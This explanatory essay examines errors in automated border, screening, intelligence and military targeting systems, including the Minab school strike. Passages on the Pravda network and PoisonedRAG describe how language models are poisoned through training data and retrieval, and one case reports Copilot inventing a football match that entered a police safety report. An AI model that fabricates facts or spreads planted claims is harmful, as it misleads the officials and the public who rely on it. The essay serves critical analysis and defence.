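CAPA's *ACI EUROPE and A4E call for 'immediate' EES operational changes* reports that on 12 October airports and airlines asked the EU to prevent duplicate files and to restore the right to suspend EES partially when queues get too long. Preventing duplicates would make the records more reliable, but more suspensions would probably make them less so unless staff entered the missing departures afterwards.

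According to Kosmo, nobody has a reliable figure for how many people these faults affect. Euronews' *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe* (2026) warned that errors could affect thousands, but Pasola had heard from dozens of readers. People with a grievance are more likely to write in, while those who haven't discovered the errors in their files can't. In December, Rowland's *We've been wrongly flagged in France as 90-day EES overstayers* (2026) was still collecting cases from British visitors to France.

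### What the official figures leave out

The European Commission publishes the number of refusals but not the number of errors. In February 2026, Commission official Henrik Nielsen told members of the European Parliament that EES had logged about 17 million travellers and led to roughly 16,000 refusals. About a quarter of those refused had been flagged as overstayers, according to The Connexion's *EU Entry-Exit System flags 4,000 Schengen overstayers*. Biometric Update's *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains* gives later totals of around 110 million travellers and 43,728 refusals, including 8,739 of people who would have exceeded their permitted stay.

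Even a very small error rate could account for many of those 8,739 cases. If EES wrongly showed one traveller in 50,000 as having no days left, and officers turned all of those travellers away, there would be 2,200 wrongful refusals, a quarter of the total. The real rate may be much lower, and officers may catch most of the mistakes. To find out, the Commission could compare a random sample of overstay refusals with boarding passes, stamps and airline records.

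Figures for outages are incomplete too. *Entry/Exit System* (2025), an article from that December, counted at least three major outages since November, one lasting two days. They mainly affected national connections and local equipment. eu-LISA reports 99.92% availability for the Schengen Information System, an older database of police and border alerts, or about seven hours offline a year. A similar figure for the central part of EES would not show how often border posts lost their connection to it.

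### Queues and impostors

The Commission's strongest argument for EES is that it links each file to the traveller's fingerprints. Someone who replaces his passport to hide its stamps can still be matched to his old file, and a forged stamp doesn't help him either. When EES became fully operational, the Commission called its data reliable and said it systematically detected overstayers and fraud, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*. In a report quoted in Biometric Update's *EES records 66m border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction*, the Commission credits the system with stopping criminals and impostors.

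The refusal figures are weak evidence that EES made guards better at catching offenders. The most common reason for refusal, given in 16,383 of the 43,728 cases, was that travellers had not sufficiently justified their trip. A guard can reach that conclusion by asking about a hotel booking, and guards refused people on such grounds long before EES. Refusals rose from 8,180 in the last weeks of 2025 to 19,985 in the first quarter of 2026 (The Connexion, *What reasons might lead to entry refusal from EES system*). But the later period was longer and countries were still extending the system to more travellers, so the rise does not show that guards became better at catching offenders. A count of impostors who passed the passport check but whom officers then caught by a fingerprint or face match would be much more persuasive.

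EES has so far made queues longer. Airports Council International, which represents airports, said checks took up to 70% longer and caused waits of up to three hours when only one traveller in ten had to register. The group also complained of regular outages, according to The Independent's *Warning as EU entry-exit system causing ‘three-hour waits’ at airports*. Lisbon airport returned to manual processing for three months after queues passed seven hours, according to EuroProspects' *Inside the EU’s New Border System That Answers to No One*. Biometric Update's *Frontex warns EES border queues could persist for another two years* reports that an official at Frontex, the EU's border agency, expects queues to last up to two more years.

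Queues may well shrink once most regular visitors have enrolled, because recording four fingerprints and a photograph takes longer than verifying them. The Council also expects people with biometric passports to pass more quickly at self-service machines. These are forecasts. Airports also have an interest in making the delays sound as severe as possible.

### Who would notice a false travel record

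A bribed border guard who deleted the record of a visitor's departure would leave a file just like Moyes's. The visitor would notice on his next trip, but accidental gaps are so common that investigators would have little reason to suspect a crime.

A false departure is harder to detect. If the guard instead adds an exit for a man who is still in the Schengen area, EES shows that he left on time and never lists him as an overstayer. He has no reason to complain, and officers have no alert to investigate. An agency could look for such entries by checking recorded exits against airline boarding lists, but that would not work for people recorded as leaving by car.

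There is no public evidence that anyone has done either. The 2025 article on EES found no known attacks on the central system or other serious security incidents.

### Screening passengers before they arrive

Governments start judging whether a traveller is a risk by checking his airline booking data against police databases and preset rules. In 2024 Germany processed 548 million records covering about 90% of its air passengers, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). That is more than three records for each of the 153.7 million passengers it screened that year.

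In the United States, CBP's Automated Targeting System does similar work. It compares bookings, passenger lists and other travel records with watchlists, warrants and patterns from earlier cases. CBP also uses it to vet applications for ESTA, the online permission that visitors from visa-free countries need before they fly. Officers decide what to do about the people it flags.

In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the EU's passenger-data law but interpreted it narrowly. The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains had brought the case (C-817/19), which concerned passenger screening. The court noted that five in six matches were wrong. That share is a reason to review every match, but it also shows that the reviewers did not simply approve what they received.

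The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human involvement, because the law requires authorities to set the criteria in advance. The court added that nobody may be able to tell why such a system picked out a particular passenger, which would make it hard for the passenger to challenge the result. When a human reviewer disagrees with an automated result, the reviewer's finding must prevail.

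This restriction blocks one method of data poisoning. If a system learned continuously from which passengers turned out to be harmless, a smuggling gang could send hundreds of people with clean luggage along an unusual route until the system stopped treating the route as suspicious, and then send the drugs. With fixed rules, the decoys would work only if they led an official to change the rules. The ruling is less clear about a model that a developer trains once and then freezes. Its criteria stay fixed during use, but the reasons for its decisions may be just as hard to understand.

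Fixed rules and databases can still be corrupted by accident. If an airline starts to put the month before the day in birth dates, the border agency's system will read 4 July as 7 April. A passenger may then match a stranger on a police list, and the clerk who reviews the match will probably notice the error. But a wanted man may no longer match his own entry, and then no clerk will see his case. The agency's best chance of noticing such missed matches is to monitor how many matches each airline's data produces and investigate any sudden fall.

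A clerk reviewing matches would be less likely to catch tampering with the police list, because he checks only whether the passenger is the person listed. If someone has planted a false alert under an innocent man's real name and date of birth, the clerk will correctly confirm the match. To discover the fraud, he would have to ask the authority that supposedly issued the alert what evidence it has.

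### ETIAS and the reuse of overstay records

The EU also plans to screen visitors who need no visa, using the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). These visitors will apply online for permission to enter 30 European countries. The system is not operating yet. Its official website was not accepting applications in August 2026, according to *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has since announced a launch in 2027 without giving an exact date, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*.

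Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, software will compare each application with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and screening rules. The rules combine characteristics such as age range, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The system will automatically approve applications with no matches, and officials will examine the rest. Processing will take from minutes to 30 days, according to *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement* (Price, 2026).

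Errors in EES could affect these decisions in two ways. The software will check whether EES lists the applicant as an overstayer, so an unrecorded departure could delay or jeopardize his next trip before he reaches an airport. Officials will also base the screening rules partly on EES statistics about which groups overstay unusually often.

Suppose 20,000 people visit from one city and 200 of them, or 1%, overstay. Most of the visitors fly home from the same airport, where a faulty connection loses the departure records of 200 others who left on time. EES then shows 400 overstayers, or 2%. If that looks abnormal, officials may write a rule that picks out applicants from the city, including people who have never visited Europe. An official who reviews one of these applications will find that it fits the rule. Only someone who checked the statistics against real departures would find the mistake.

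### Estimating an asylum seeker's age

Britain plans to use facial age estimation on asylum seekers who say they are children but have no reliable documents. Developers build such a tool by training a neural network on photographs of people of known age to reduce the gap between its estimates and their real ages. The tool estimates a person's age in years from a single photograph, whereas face recognition software compares two.

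In 2025 the Home Office tested seven such algorithms, according to an internal government document leaked to Wired, Lighthouse Reports and The Independent in 2026. The document does not name the companies behind them. El HuffPost's *El reconocimiento facial que usará Reino Unido para detectar la edad* reports that the algorithms regularly confused children with adults and did worse on people from sub-Saharan Africa, the largest group crossing the Channel in small boats. For African women, some algorithms had an error of 4.6 years, enough for a girl of little more than 13 to pass for 18.

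If 4.6 years is an average error, many mistakes will be larger. If the errors also follow a bell curve centred on the true age, that average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.8 years. The share of people judged adult then depends on where the government sets the threshold.

| Estimated age required to count as an adult | 16-year-olds judged adult | 20-year-olds judged children |
|---|---|---|
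| 18 | 36% | 36% |
| 21 | 19% | 57% |
| 25 | 6% | 81% |

These figures are illustrations rather than test results, and an algorithm that overestimates one group's ages would do worse. They show that a stricter threshold cannot make up for a tool's inaccuracy. With the threshold at 25, the tool still classifies about one 16-year-old in 17 as an adult, and it now wrongly classifies most young adults as children.

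A child mistaken for an adult may end up sharing a room with adult strangers, and an adult mistaken for a child may end up living among children. Officials who judge age from appearance make these mistakes too. To show that the software makes fewer, the Home Office would have to test the software and the officials on the same people, including enough African girls and women to measure the errors that the leaked document describes.

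A government spokesman told Wired that the tool would be an additional check and would neither replace nor overrule human judgement. In cases of doubt, officials would treat applicants as children until they had carried out a fuller assessment. This safeguard could prevent most of the harm, but only if the official is still unsure after seeing the tool's estimate. An official who thinks a girl is about 17 and sees an estimate of 23 may treat the disagreement as a reason for doubt, or may simply accept the estimate.

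The government also disbanded a scientific committee that was meant to advise it on determining age. One member, Tim Cole, an emeritus professor of statistics at University College London, was qualified to check the kind of error that the document reports. He called the estimates terribly inaccurate and said the members were not allowed to highlight the method's shortcomings. The spokesman said the government disbanded the committee because the work required different areas of expertise.

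Wrong birth dates in the records attached to training photographs could accidentally corrupt a model. When refugees don't know their exact date of birth, officials often record 1 January of an estimated year, and a model trained on such records would learn these guesses as true birth dates. A reception centre could also introduce a fault by installing a camera with harsh overhead light, which deepens lines and shadows on a face.

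Someone who wanted fewer applicants to qualify as children could alter the model to add two years to every estimate. Under the table's assumptions, with the threshold at 18, the share of 16-year-olds classified as adults would rise from 36% to 50%. Neither an official nor an applicant could detect this from one case, because a two-year mistake is well within the tool's ordinary error. A tester with photographs of 1,000 people of known age could detect it easily, because the average error in such a sample would normally be within about 0.4 years of the tool's true average error. But asylum seekers without documents rarely have a proven age, and a government that tested the tool only before buying it would miss any change made afterwards.

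## Intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts piece together intercepted calls, satellite images, informants' reports and news articles to assess what a foreign government or armed group is doing or plans to do. Often nobody ever learns for certain whether an assessment was right, so analysts seldom have known answers to check their work against. Agencies now use AI at almost every step between the raw material and the finished assessment.

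### Where AI enters the work

An intercepted phone call goes through several programs before an analyst reads about it. One program selects which calls to keep. Others transcribe and translate the call, a search program finds it when an analyst asks a relevant question, and a language model may shorten it to a sentence. In satellite images, a model marks vehicles and new buildings, and people mostly look at what it has marked.

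Small losses of meaning add up when several programs work in sequence. If each of five programs preserves the meaning 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, the meaning survives all five only about 90% of the time, even though each program would look acceptable when tested alone.

Sorting mistakes are the hardest to see, because nobody reviews what the program discards. Suppose an agency intercepts a million calls a day and keeps 10,000, and the 990,000 it discards include 50 that mattered. Even if a supervisor listened to 1,000 randomly chosen discarded calls, there would be only about a 5% chance of hearing any of the 50. Translation errors can also go unnoticed. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program translating a call about who will collect a package has to guess. If it writes "he", an analyst may rule out the woman who is coming to collect it.

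CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the projects included data processing and translation. Ellis also promised AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analysis software, and he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

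Ellis said the AI coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but he also said it would help draft key judgements, the conclusions at the front of an assessment. A busy minister may read nothing else. An analyst who edits a drafted conclusion does a different job from one who reaches it from the evidence, even if both approve the same text. Ellis's other examples, editing for clarity and comparing drafts with the agency's standards, carry less risk because the analyst has already done the reasoning.

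Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) suggests that the CIA's report may have been the first of its kind anywhere. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, has a competing claim. Its director at the time, Frank Whitworth, said in June 2025 that it was already circulating standardised products that no human had touched, and that it labelled them as machine-made. Both claims may be true, because a template filled in from image detections is much narrower than a written assessment.

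In the same month, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, said AI had scanned files on the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy for anything that should stay secret, which people would once have done page by page. Britain's MI6 was also using AI by 2024, according to Semafor. That September, the heads of MI6 and the CIA wrote in the Financial Times that their services used generative AI to summarise material, come up with ideas and find key information in large amounts of data.

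These statements are evidence that agencies use AI, but not that they depend on it. The officials also chose what to disclose, and an agency is more likely to announce its first AI report than to disclose that it had to withdraw one.

### Why a wrong assessment is harder to notice than a wrong face match

Errors in intelligence assessments are harder to catch than errors in face matching. A man misidentified by a face matcher is there to object, and an officer can take his fingerprints. If an assessment wrongly concludes that a foreign minister opposes a treaty, the minister will probably never hear of it, and no measurement of him would show what he thinks of the treaty.

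Later events provide only a limited check on an AI model's assessments. If analysts warn of an attack, the government reinforces the border and no attack comes, the warning may have been wrong or may have prevented the attack. Assessments are also probabilistic, so one surprise proves little. An agency that rates events as 70% likely when they happen only 60% of the time is overconfident, but it would need more than 80 such judgements with clear outcomes to distinguish the gap from chance. It may have replaced the model several times before it has that many.

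Secrecy removes another check. An agency protects its informants by describing them vaguely, for instance as "a source with good access", and by limiting who reads their reports. The one person who knows that this source has a grudge against the minister may not be cleared to read the summary that relies on him.

The summary can also mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, eight of ten reports on whether a neighbouring country is about to mobilise might repeat a rumour that it is, while the other two, from people inside its defence ministry, deny it. If a model writes that "most reporting indicates preparations for mobilisation", an analyst who checks the references will find that they support the sentence. To see what is wrong with it, she would have to read all ten reports, which the summary was meant to save her from doing.

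To test whether a model omits important evidence from its summaries, an agency can take old files, add one report that ought to change the conclusion, and count how often the summaries mention it. This test covers only the kinds of evidence the testers thought of, but it is much better than asking analysts whether they find the summaries useful.

### The match that never took place

The best-documented case of AI inventing a fact in an official threat assessment comes from a British police force rather than an intelligence service. On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which brings together the council, the police and others to advise on safety at sports grounds, decided to bar fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. According to the Home Affairs Committee's inquiry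 report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), its assessment of the disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier tipped the force towards a ban.

The ban caused an outcry, and the group met again on 24 October to reconsider. For that meeting the police wrote a report saying that Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United in the Europa Conference League. That match never took place. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening, in a different competition. The invented match had a plausible opponent, date and tournament, so a reader had no reason to doubt it without checking a fixture list.

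The force took until January to explain where the match came from. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. A few days later he wrote to correct this, saying that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, reports that someone in the force had called the match "an AI hallucination", meaning something a language model makes up. The MPs concluded that Guildford had not knowingly misled them, because his staff had not told him. They also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

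The fictitious match first appeared a week after the original ban, so it did not cause it. It contributed to the reconsideration, which the group's chair described as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, stated that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, which fits the dates only if it meant the decision to keep the ban. Maccabi had also announced by 24 October that it would turn down any tickets, so a different decision that day might not have brought any of its fans to the stadium.

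The group received other AI material before the ban. When the chair asked for a clearer rationale, a senior officer replied on 10 October with a letter about Amsterdam, and the committee traces some of its contents to an AI search. The letter claimed that people "were thrown into the river", and the later report blamed Maccabi fans for this. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The officer's force did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when it briefed the group on 16 October, but Cooke points out that the commanders would have had them in mind when they made their recommendation.

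Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October, and people, not just Copilot, contributed many of them. The report gave the number of Dutch officers on duty in Amsterdam as 5,000. Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption". Cooke attributes the pattern to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. People with that bias were unlikely to scrutinise a false match that fitted the story.

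The force's dedicated intelligence unit might have caught the error, but some of the material never went through it, and the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The errors came to light largely because The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about them. Intelligence is rarely this easy to check, since the events were public and the supposed source was a friendly police force that answered questions. A fabricated meeting between two foreign officials would be harder to detect because there would be no public schedule to check it against.

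The invented match was an ordinary error for a language model, and the makers of these models warn that they invent things. CNA's *UK police officers investigated for misconduct over Israeli soccer fans' ban* reports that Guildford retired in January. The IOPC is investigating him and four others, including a staff member who allegedly took false information from AI searches and failed to keep it out of the briefings. The allegations are unproven. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the inspectorate recommended strict quality checks on all AI-assisted police intelligence, and that members of safety groups declare when they have used AI. Labelling the match "from Copilot, unchecked" would have taken almost no effort and would probably have led someone to check the fixture list.

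### Planted sources and the Pravda network

Nobody intended Copilot to invent false information, but an adversary who wants a model to give a particular wrong answer can publish that answer where the model will find it.

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence AI models. Its well over a hundred websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media accounts in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed part of the network in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, which campaigns against disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The group suspected that the sites exist mainly for web crawlers and AI models, because they are clumsy and attract few human visitors.

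In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) explains how data poisoning differs from ordinary propaganda. A propagandist has to get people to read his article, whereas the target of data poisoning may never see the article and may instead encounter its claims in an answer from a system she trusts. Hershkovitz adds that the network's content has entered several language editions of Wikipedia, which both developers and analysts use heavily.

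One way the material can reach a model is through training data that developers collect from the web. The false claim then becomes part of the model and stays there until they retrain it. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents in their experiments, but no other training data competed with their trigger phrase. A false claim about a famous battle has to compete with thousands of accurate pages, so the 250 figure is a poor guide to how much material this would take. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones, so better models may not be safer from poisoning.

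The other way is through retrieval, which can happen within hours of publication. This poisoning is easier to undo because the operator can see which page the search program fetched and block the site.

Laboratory experiments show that retrieval poisoning can be very effective. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five texts to a database of millions for each question they wanted a system to get wrong. Part of each text closely resembled the question, often by repeating it, so that the search program would rank the text highly. The rest supported the wrong answer, which the systems then gave about 90% of the time. But the researchers knew which questions the user would ask and could add texts directly to the database. An outsider has to guess the questions and get texts past whatever process selects documents for the database.

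Measurements disagree on how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It gave each chatbot every claim in three forms: a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone trying to spread the claim. In March 2025 it reported that about a third of the 450 answers repeated the falsehood, 48% debunked it, and the rest did neither. Fifty-six of the answers linked to the network's pages.

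Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much less disinformation in a study that the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review published later that year. They questioned four chatbots about claims linked to the network. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites. Most of these references appeared in answers about narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They therefore blamed gaps in the available information rather than successful manipulation of the models.

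The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods that the network was pushing, and two of its three prompts invited a bad answer, so its figure is closer to a worst case than to an average user's experience. Neither study separated the effects of training and retrieval, and developers have since replaced the tested models.

The second study's explanation is less reassuring for an intelligence agency than for the general public. Most people ask chatbots about subjects with thousands of good pages, whereas analysts ask about a deputy governor, a village or a small shipping company, which may have only three. If the search step returns eight documents and the network has published twenty versions of its story, planted pages can fill the other five places without displacing anything reliable. An agency whose system searches only its own files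 avoids this problem unless somebody copies the planted pages into those files as open-source reporting.

There is no public evidence that material from the network has changed an intelligence assessment. Such evidence would be hard to find even if the material had changed one, since the agency would have to admit it.

### When two sources are really one

Planted material does the most damage when an analyst and a model both use it. Suppose the visitor from the boarding gate works for a small engineering firm. An analyst wants to know whether the firm supplies a foreign missile programme, and initially puts the chance at 20%. She then reads on a web page that it does, through a named shipping agent. To check the claim, she asks the agency's AI system about the firm without mentioning the page. She gets the answer that the firm has reportedly supplied the programme since 2024, through the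 same shipping agent.

She takes the shared detail as confirmation. But the search step had fetched the same page, and the model had reworded it.

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. In this example, such a page is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The table shows how far counting each repetition as a separate source can mislead her.

| What she has seen | If she counts each as independent | If all repeat one honest page | If a hostile service planted the page |
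|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The web page | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| The model's answer as well | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| A colleague's model as well | 94% | 50% | 20% |

The last column stays at 20% because a hostile service would have published the page whether or not the firm was guilty. The page therefore gives the analyst no information about the firm's guilt, even though she is 94% sure of it.

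Once she files her assessment, it becomes part of the agency's own reporting. The next year, another analyst's search returns it alongside the web page, and the claim seems to have one more source. Taking down the page by then would not remove the claim from the agency's files.

Analysts have always had to watch for circular reporting, in which one source comes back through several channels. A careful reader notices when two reports share an odd phrase or a spelling mistake, which means they probably have a common origin. A language model removes those clues because it rewrites everything in its own fluent style.

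Analysts can also test an AI system in a way that was never possible with human sources. They can block a suspect web page and its copies, then ask the question again. If a claim disappears from the answer, the model had no other evidence for it. The test only works if the system records what it retrieved, and it fails if the model learned the claim during training. Asking a second company's model is a weaker test, because both models may search the same web.

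### Curveball

A false source can mislead intelligence services even when they don't use AI. An Iraqi engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, arrived in Germany in 1999 and told its foreign intelligence service that Iraq was building biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans did not let American intelligence officers question him but passed about a hundred reports of what he said to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which code-named him Curveball. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, used his story at the United Nations to argue for war. After the invasion, inspectors found no such laboratories, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted to The Guardian that he had made them up.

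A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the American assessment of Iraq's biological weapons rested almost entirely on this one man. Powell had told the UN that other sources supported the man's account. One of them was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified as a fabricator, but its warning did not reach the people preparing the speech.

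Almost everything in the example of the engineering firm has happened before: one bad source, secrecy that kept people from examining it, and false corroboration. Better software would not necessarily have helped. A model asked in 2002 to summarise the file on mobile laboratories would have found a hundred detailed and consistent reports, all from al-Janabi. If the German service's doubts about him were in a separate file, the summary would have made the case for the laboratories' existence look stronger.

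The main change is that deception now takes less effort and carries less risk. Al-Janabi, known as Curveball, had to keep up his story through months of interviews, while the Germans could watch him and form an opinion of him. Somebody who plants web pages never meets an interrogator, and can try a thousand stories at once and lose nothing if 999 fail. A model can also produce a falsehood that nobody intended, as with the West Ham match, so an investigator looking for a motive will find none. However, anyone can usually examine a planted page, whereas the Americans could not question al-Janabi in person.

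### Suspicion by pattern: SKYNET

Analysts also use AI to pick out people whose behaviour resembles that of known suspects. The best-known example is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. In May 2015, The Intercept published slides about it from the documents Edward Snowden leaked. The slides date from around 2012, so they show how the NSA reasoned then, not how its current systems perform.

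The NSA had records from about 55 million phones. For each phone, the agency's software calculated about 80 features, such as where the phone travelled, whether it mostly received calls, and how often its owner swapped SIM cards. A random forest then scored each phone by combining the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The NSA trained the model to recognise couriers using just seven known ones and a random sample of other phone users.

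According to the slides, the program at its best setting missed half the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.008% of other people, down from 0.18% in an earlier version. In a population of 55 million, the lower rate would mean 4,400 people wrongly flagged. If Pakistan had 100 couriers, the program would have found 50 of them, and about one flagged person in 90 would have been a courier, compared with one in 2,000 at the earlier rate.

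Even those rates were unreliable. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told Ars Technica in 2016 that the NSA had too few known couriers to train and test such a model properly. With only seven, one person wrongly labelled as a courier would make up a seventh of the program's examples. Couriers the NSA had not found may also have behaved differently from the seven it had.

Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A reporter who covers militants visits the same cities as their couriers and talks to some of the same people, so the software had found the pattern correctly, but the interpretation of it was wrong. The slide that labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied, also gave his employer as Al Jazeera,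 so an analyst could see the innocent explanation alongside the accusation.

The slides can also be used to defend the method. A program that narrows 55 million phones to a few thousand saves a lot of work if analysts treat the result as a list of people to investigate. They can then discard the journalists, as German staff discard false hits on air passengers. The harm depends on what the agency does with a name before anyone has investigated it.

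The SKYNET slides do not connect any score to an air strike, so they do not show that the program was killing thousands of innocent people, as Ars Technica's headline suggested it might be. Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, fearing that he was on a list of people it meant to kill. A federal judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because his appearance in the slides was not enough to show that he was on such a list.

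## Military decision support

In the SKYNET slides, a high score marked a phone as worth a closer look. Military decision-support systems go further, turning a person or building marked on a map into a proposed strike that a commander can approve.

### From sensor to commander

The Maven Smart System grew out of a project the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage automatically. It now combines feeds from many sensors, ranks possible targets and helps staff draft strike packages, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

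Suppose a drone films lorries beside a warehouse, a satellite photographs the roof, and a listening post picks up a radio signal nearby. In an older headquarters, three teams might have kept these on separate screens. A system like Maven plots all three on one map by place and time, and image recognition models mark the lorries. The map can also show what military databases already record about the address, for example that it is a supply depot.

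The software can then propose the warehouse as a target and rank it against hundreds of others. A ranking might put air defences first, or targets that could soon move. Staff prepare a strike package for each target they select. This plan names the weapon, the aircraft or ship that will fire it, the exact aiming point and the expected damage nearby. Lawyers review the plan, and a commander approves or rejects it.

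Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven had matched, with about 20 people, a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven also made many ordinary errors. Bloomberg reported the same year that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The image recognition has probably improved since. But even a perfect model can only identify what a picture shows, such as a two-storey building with a courtyard, and information about who uses the building usually has to come from the database.

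US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy drone, which circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into the radar, fits this definition. Maven is not an autonomous weapon because it doesn't fire anything, and the Tomahawk cruise missiles that hit Minab flew to aiming points set before launch. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not have prevented the strike.

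### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The site had once been inside the base. Livingstone reports that Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall separating them to between 2013 and 2016. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the walls and separate entrances were complete no later than 2017. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games.

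In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them. The note went into a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both, had historically given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles, according to The New York Times (2026). That may be why the site kept its military label despite several staff reviews.

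The New York Times also reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Such images would date from about 2019, after the pitch and the painted walls had appeared. So either the images were older or less detailed than reported, or the people who looked at them did not recognise the playground.

The New Indian Express, drawing partly on Bloomberg, reports that talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the war and that planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days. One site entered Maven with its old label. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the site and remained highly confident in the label throughout.

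Two further checks might have brought in separate evidence. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had a team for reducing civilian harm, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site. American targeting doctrine also includes an optional step called vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it. Making vetting compulsory could prevent a repeat if nobody did, but if staff vetted the target and still missed the school, the vetting process itself needs fixing.

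On the morning of 28 February 2026, staff at the school heard that war had begun and started calling parents to collect their children. Within about half an hour, two missiles hit the school, less than a minute apart by one teacher's account. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, collected these accounts.

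Airwars identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child, replacing an earlier Iranian figure of 168. American reports give higher tolls, with at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The two counts based on named victims differ by only one, so a toll in the high 150s is the best supported.

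### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school without offering evidence. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

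The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the full investigation into the Iran school strike was coming to an end. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon responded that the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over the findings.

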